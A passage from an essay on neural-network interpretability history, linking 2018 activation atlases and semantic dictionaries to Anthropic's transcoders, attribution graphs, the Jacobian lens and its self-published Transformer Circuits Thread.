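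In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter and his co-authors listed the loss of this structure among the atlas's limitations. They "vaguely" suspected that a clever use of matrix factorization could recover some of it, and they hoped for similar tools for text. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues described the autoencoder's way of splitting activations as a matrix factorization, but the reasons they gave for their method were superposition and earlier research on dictionary learning, the general name for finding such sets of directions. Carter and Olah co-wrote both articles, and the method in the second resembles the solution suggested in the first, but the evidence does not show that the atlas led to the map.

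### From a floppy ear to an attribution graph

The 2018 interfaces let a user work backward from the label "Labrador retriever" to a dog's head and then to a floppy ear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for a language model's prediction of the next token. Its attribution graph is a diagram whose nodes are active features, the tokens of the prompt and the possible next tokens. Each link gives the contribution of one node to another. Clicking on a feature shows information about it, including text that activates it, much as a semantic dictionary uses pictures to show what a feature responds to.

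The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder learns to calculate the output of the model's feed-forward layers from their input, using only a few active features at a time, whereas an autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, has 30 million features. Optimizing one prompt per feature would take a single graphics processor about 190 years, at 200 seconds per prompt. Thompson and Sklar, who had published the dreaming method a year earlier, co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, but the article uses real text to describe its features.

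To build a graph for one prompt, the program replaces the feed-forward layers with the transcoder and adds a correction wherever the transcoder's output is wrong. It also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from earlier ones. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is then

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the rate at which t's total input rises with it. This is the formula from 2018, activation times gradient. In InceptionV1 it only approximated the relationship between distant layers, but Ameisen and colleagues have removed or frozen every nonlinear step between the features. The contributions to a feature therefore add up exactly to its total input. The feature passes this total on if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise.

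Suppose the threshold is 3 and two earlier features contribute 2 each. The total is 4, so the activation is 4, and the links account for all of it. Removing one of the earlier features lowers the total to 2, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to zero rather than 2. A link therefore shows how much a source contributed to this particular result, which can differ from how much the result would change without that source.

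Ameisen and colleagues suppress features in the original model to see how its output changes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, their attribution graph shows one path that computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which kept the correct tens digit but had the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the separate paths than for the exact arithmetic.

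Addition also showed that examples from real text can mislead. Judging by text alone, the researchers thought a feature responded to any sum that ends in 5, because of what came next in the examples, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. This was the same kind of confusion as between the dog's ear and the lawn. Ameisen and colleagues could see the difference once they plotted each feature's response to all two-digit additions. Cammarata's group had tested curve detectors with drawn curves for much the same reason. Mistaken labels are probably more common in other subjects, since few are as orderly as arithmetic.

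### What the graphs leave out

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The program removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the explained behavior by about a fifth but still leaves hundreds of nodes. Researchers then group similar features by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. In 2018, the Google team found its groups automatically, using matrix factorization. Both the manual and the automatic groups apply only to the input being studied.

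Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model looks at a particular word. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model looked there because the word before it was "Aunt". The corrections are also unexplained. In a disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were corrections, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

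The corrections also make the graph match the original model's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder works the same way inside. Without them, the largest transcoder for a small research model led to the same next token as the original model in only half of the test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest ones. Predictions about the effects of suppressing a feature were fairly good a few layers later and much worse many layers later. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study a wide range of Claude 3.5 Haiku's abilities, and the same limits apply there.

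Ameisen and colleagues credit Olah's group with the definition of a circuit and describe their work as a partial return to that group's original goal, so the debt to the Circuits articles is documented. They name a method by Dunefsky and colleagues, who also used transcoders, as the closest precedent for their graphs. The graphs also closely resemble the 2018 interfaces, and Carter and Olah worked on both, but activation times gradient was already widely used and could have come from elsewhere.

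Anthropic later released open-source code for making the graphs, with a demonstration notebook and examples on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models. Outsiders can start from the notebook or from finished graphs, as they once could with Lucid and Microscope. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have reproduced and extended the method.

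### The Transformer Circuits Thread

This work's influence is most explicit in how Anthropic publishes. On the home page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website that carries these articles, the researchers write that the Distill Circuits articles inspired the project. They say they would previously have submitted to Distill, but because it is on hiatus, they follow David Ha's example and make their own websites. They cite activation atlases as a "striking example" of what interactive articles can offer.

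A recent article there, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation vector from the middle of a model into a list of words. Anthropic announced the article on July 6, 2026, in *A global workspace in language models*. The method measures how a small change to the vector would change the model's final layer, at that token and all later ones. It averages these rates over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J, for each layer. For a new activation vector h, it multiplies J by h and converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

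Like a semantic dictionary, the lens replaces unreadable numbers with something people recognize, but it requires no optimization. It also resembles the class labels in an activation atlas. The atlas program labeled a cell by multiplying each activation vector by its own gradient and averaging the results, while the lens averages the gradients before multiplying. Gurnee and colleagues present the lens as an improvement on the "logit lens", an earlier method for language models, so the atlas is again not a documented source for the lens.

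One of the article's interactive figures lets readers point at any token and layer to see the lens's top words. The prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counts, the lens shows "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token, and the words it shows in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise.

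The website also publishes work that is less finished. Anthropic's researchers ask readers of *Circuits Updates* (2026) to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. Distill, with its long reviews and polished diagrams, had no category for such work.

Self-published articles have still received some outside criticism. Ameisen and colleagues thank more than 30 people for comments on a draft, including Yoshua Bengio, Neel Nanda and Martin Wattenberg. For the 2026 article, Anthropic published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory of consciousness that the article compares its findings to. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that the article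 was still changing in May and June, partly in response to their questions. Like a journal's reviewers, they influenced the article before publication, and readers can see their comments. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and no independent editor could have rejected the article.
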